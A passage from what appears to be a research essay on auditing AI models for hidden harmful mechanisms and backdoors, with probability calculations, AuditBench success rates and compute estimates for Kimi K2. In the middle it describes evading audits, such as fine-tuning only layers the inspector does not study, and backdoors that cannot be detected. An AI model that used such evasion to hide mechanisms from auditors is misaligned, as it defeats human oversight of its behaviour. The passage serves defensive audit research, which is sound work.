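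A calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that its peer has a harmful hidden mechanism, and uses an audit that finds such mechanisms with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

0.1 × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × s)

| Success rate of the audit (s) | Chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean result |
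|---|---|
| 22%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench* | 8% |
| 58%, the best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 91%, activation differences after narrow fine-tuning | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first three rates come from models that were not designed to defeat these particular tools. If a developer knew the inspector's method, the success rate could fall close to zero. For instance, if the inspector always studied the middle layer, the developer could fine-tune only the last few layers.

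The inspector can make this harder by choosing at random which features to examine. If it examines 10% of them and a harmful mechanism uses 20 features, it has an 88% chance of examining at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9^20). If it recognised only one in ten of the harmful features it examined, its chance of recognising at least one would be 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

One argument for a complete analysis is that partial coverage gives the least assurance where someone has a motive to hide something. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about jailbreaks, which people can now find only by trial and error. He argues that if people could look inside models systematically, they might be able to block all jailbreaks.

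The weakness of this case is that the affordable versions of a complete analysis have gaps too. The low case would miss most concepts much rarer than one in 16 million tokens, and some planted backdoors are undetectable in principle. The analysis would also have to be almost perfectly complete to change the conclusion much. In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggested avoiding this problem by building a new model from only the 99.9% that researchers understand. Another replied that existing explanations account for only 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they describe. Nanda added that a dictionary's reconstruction could carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features. The replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built was far from a 99.9% match for the original.

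### Which analysis answers which question

The compute figures are estimates for Kimi K2, on the same assumptions as before.

| Question | Cheapest analysis that can answer it | Compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this concept present? | A linear probe trained on labelled examples | Minutes on one H100 | Forms of the concept unlike the examples |
| What drives this behaviour? | Change the prompt and run the model again. If that fails, trace a few attribution graphs and switch off the main features. | Minutes, or 100 to 15,000 H100-hours with new transcoders | Causes in attention, and different causes on other prompts |
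| What did fine-tuning change? | Activation differences, then a crosscoder | Seconds, then about 130 chip-hours | Flaws in the base model, and the effects of varied training data |
| Is there nothing harmful anywhere? | No analysis can confirm this. An audit by many AI investigators can refute it. | Probably a few H100-hours for the audit | Anything that someone hid from the method used |

For the last question, the inspector should start with the audit, because one confirmed harmful mechanism is enough to refuse the peer. If the audit finds nothing, about 220,000 H100-hours of random sampling can show that misbehaviour is rarer than one in a billion ordinary conversations, and the low case can extend the search to every layer. The high case would take about 1,100 times as much compute as the low case and could still miss a planted trigger. After the low case, the inspector would probably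 gain more from seeing the peer's training data or giving the peer less to control.
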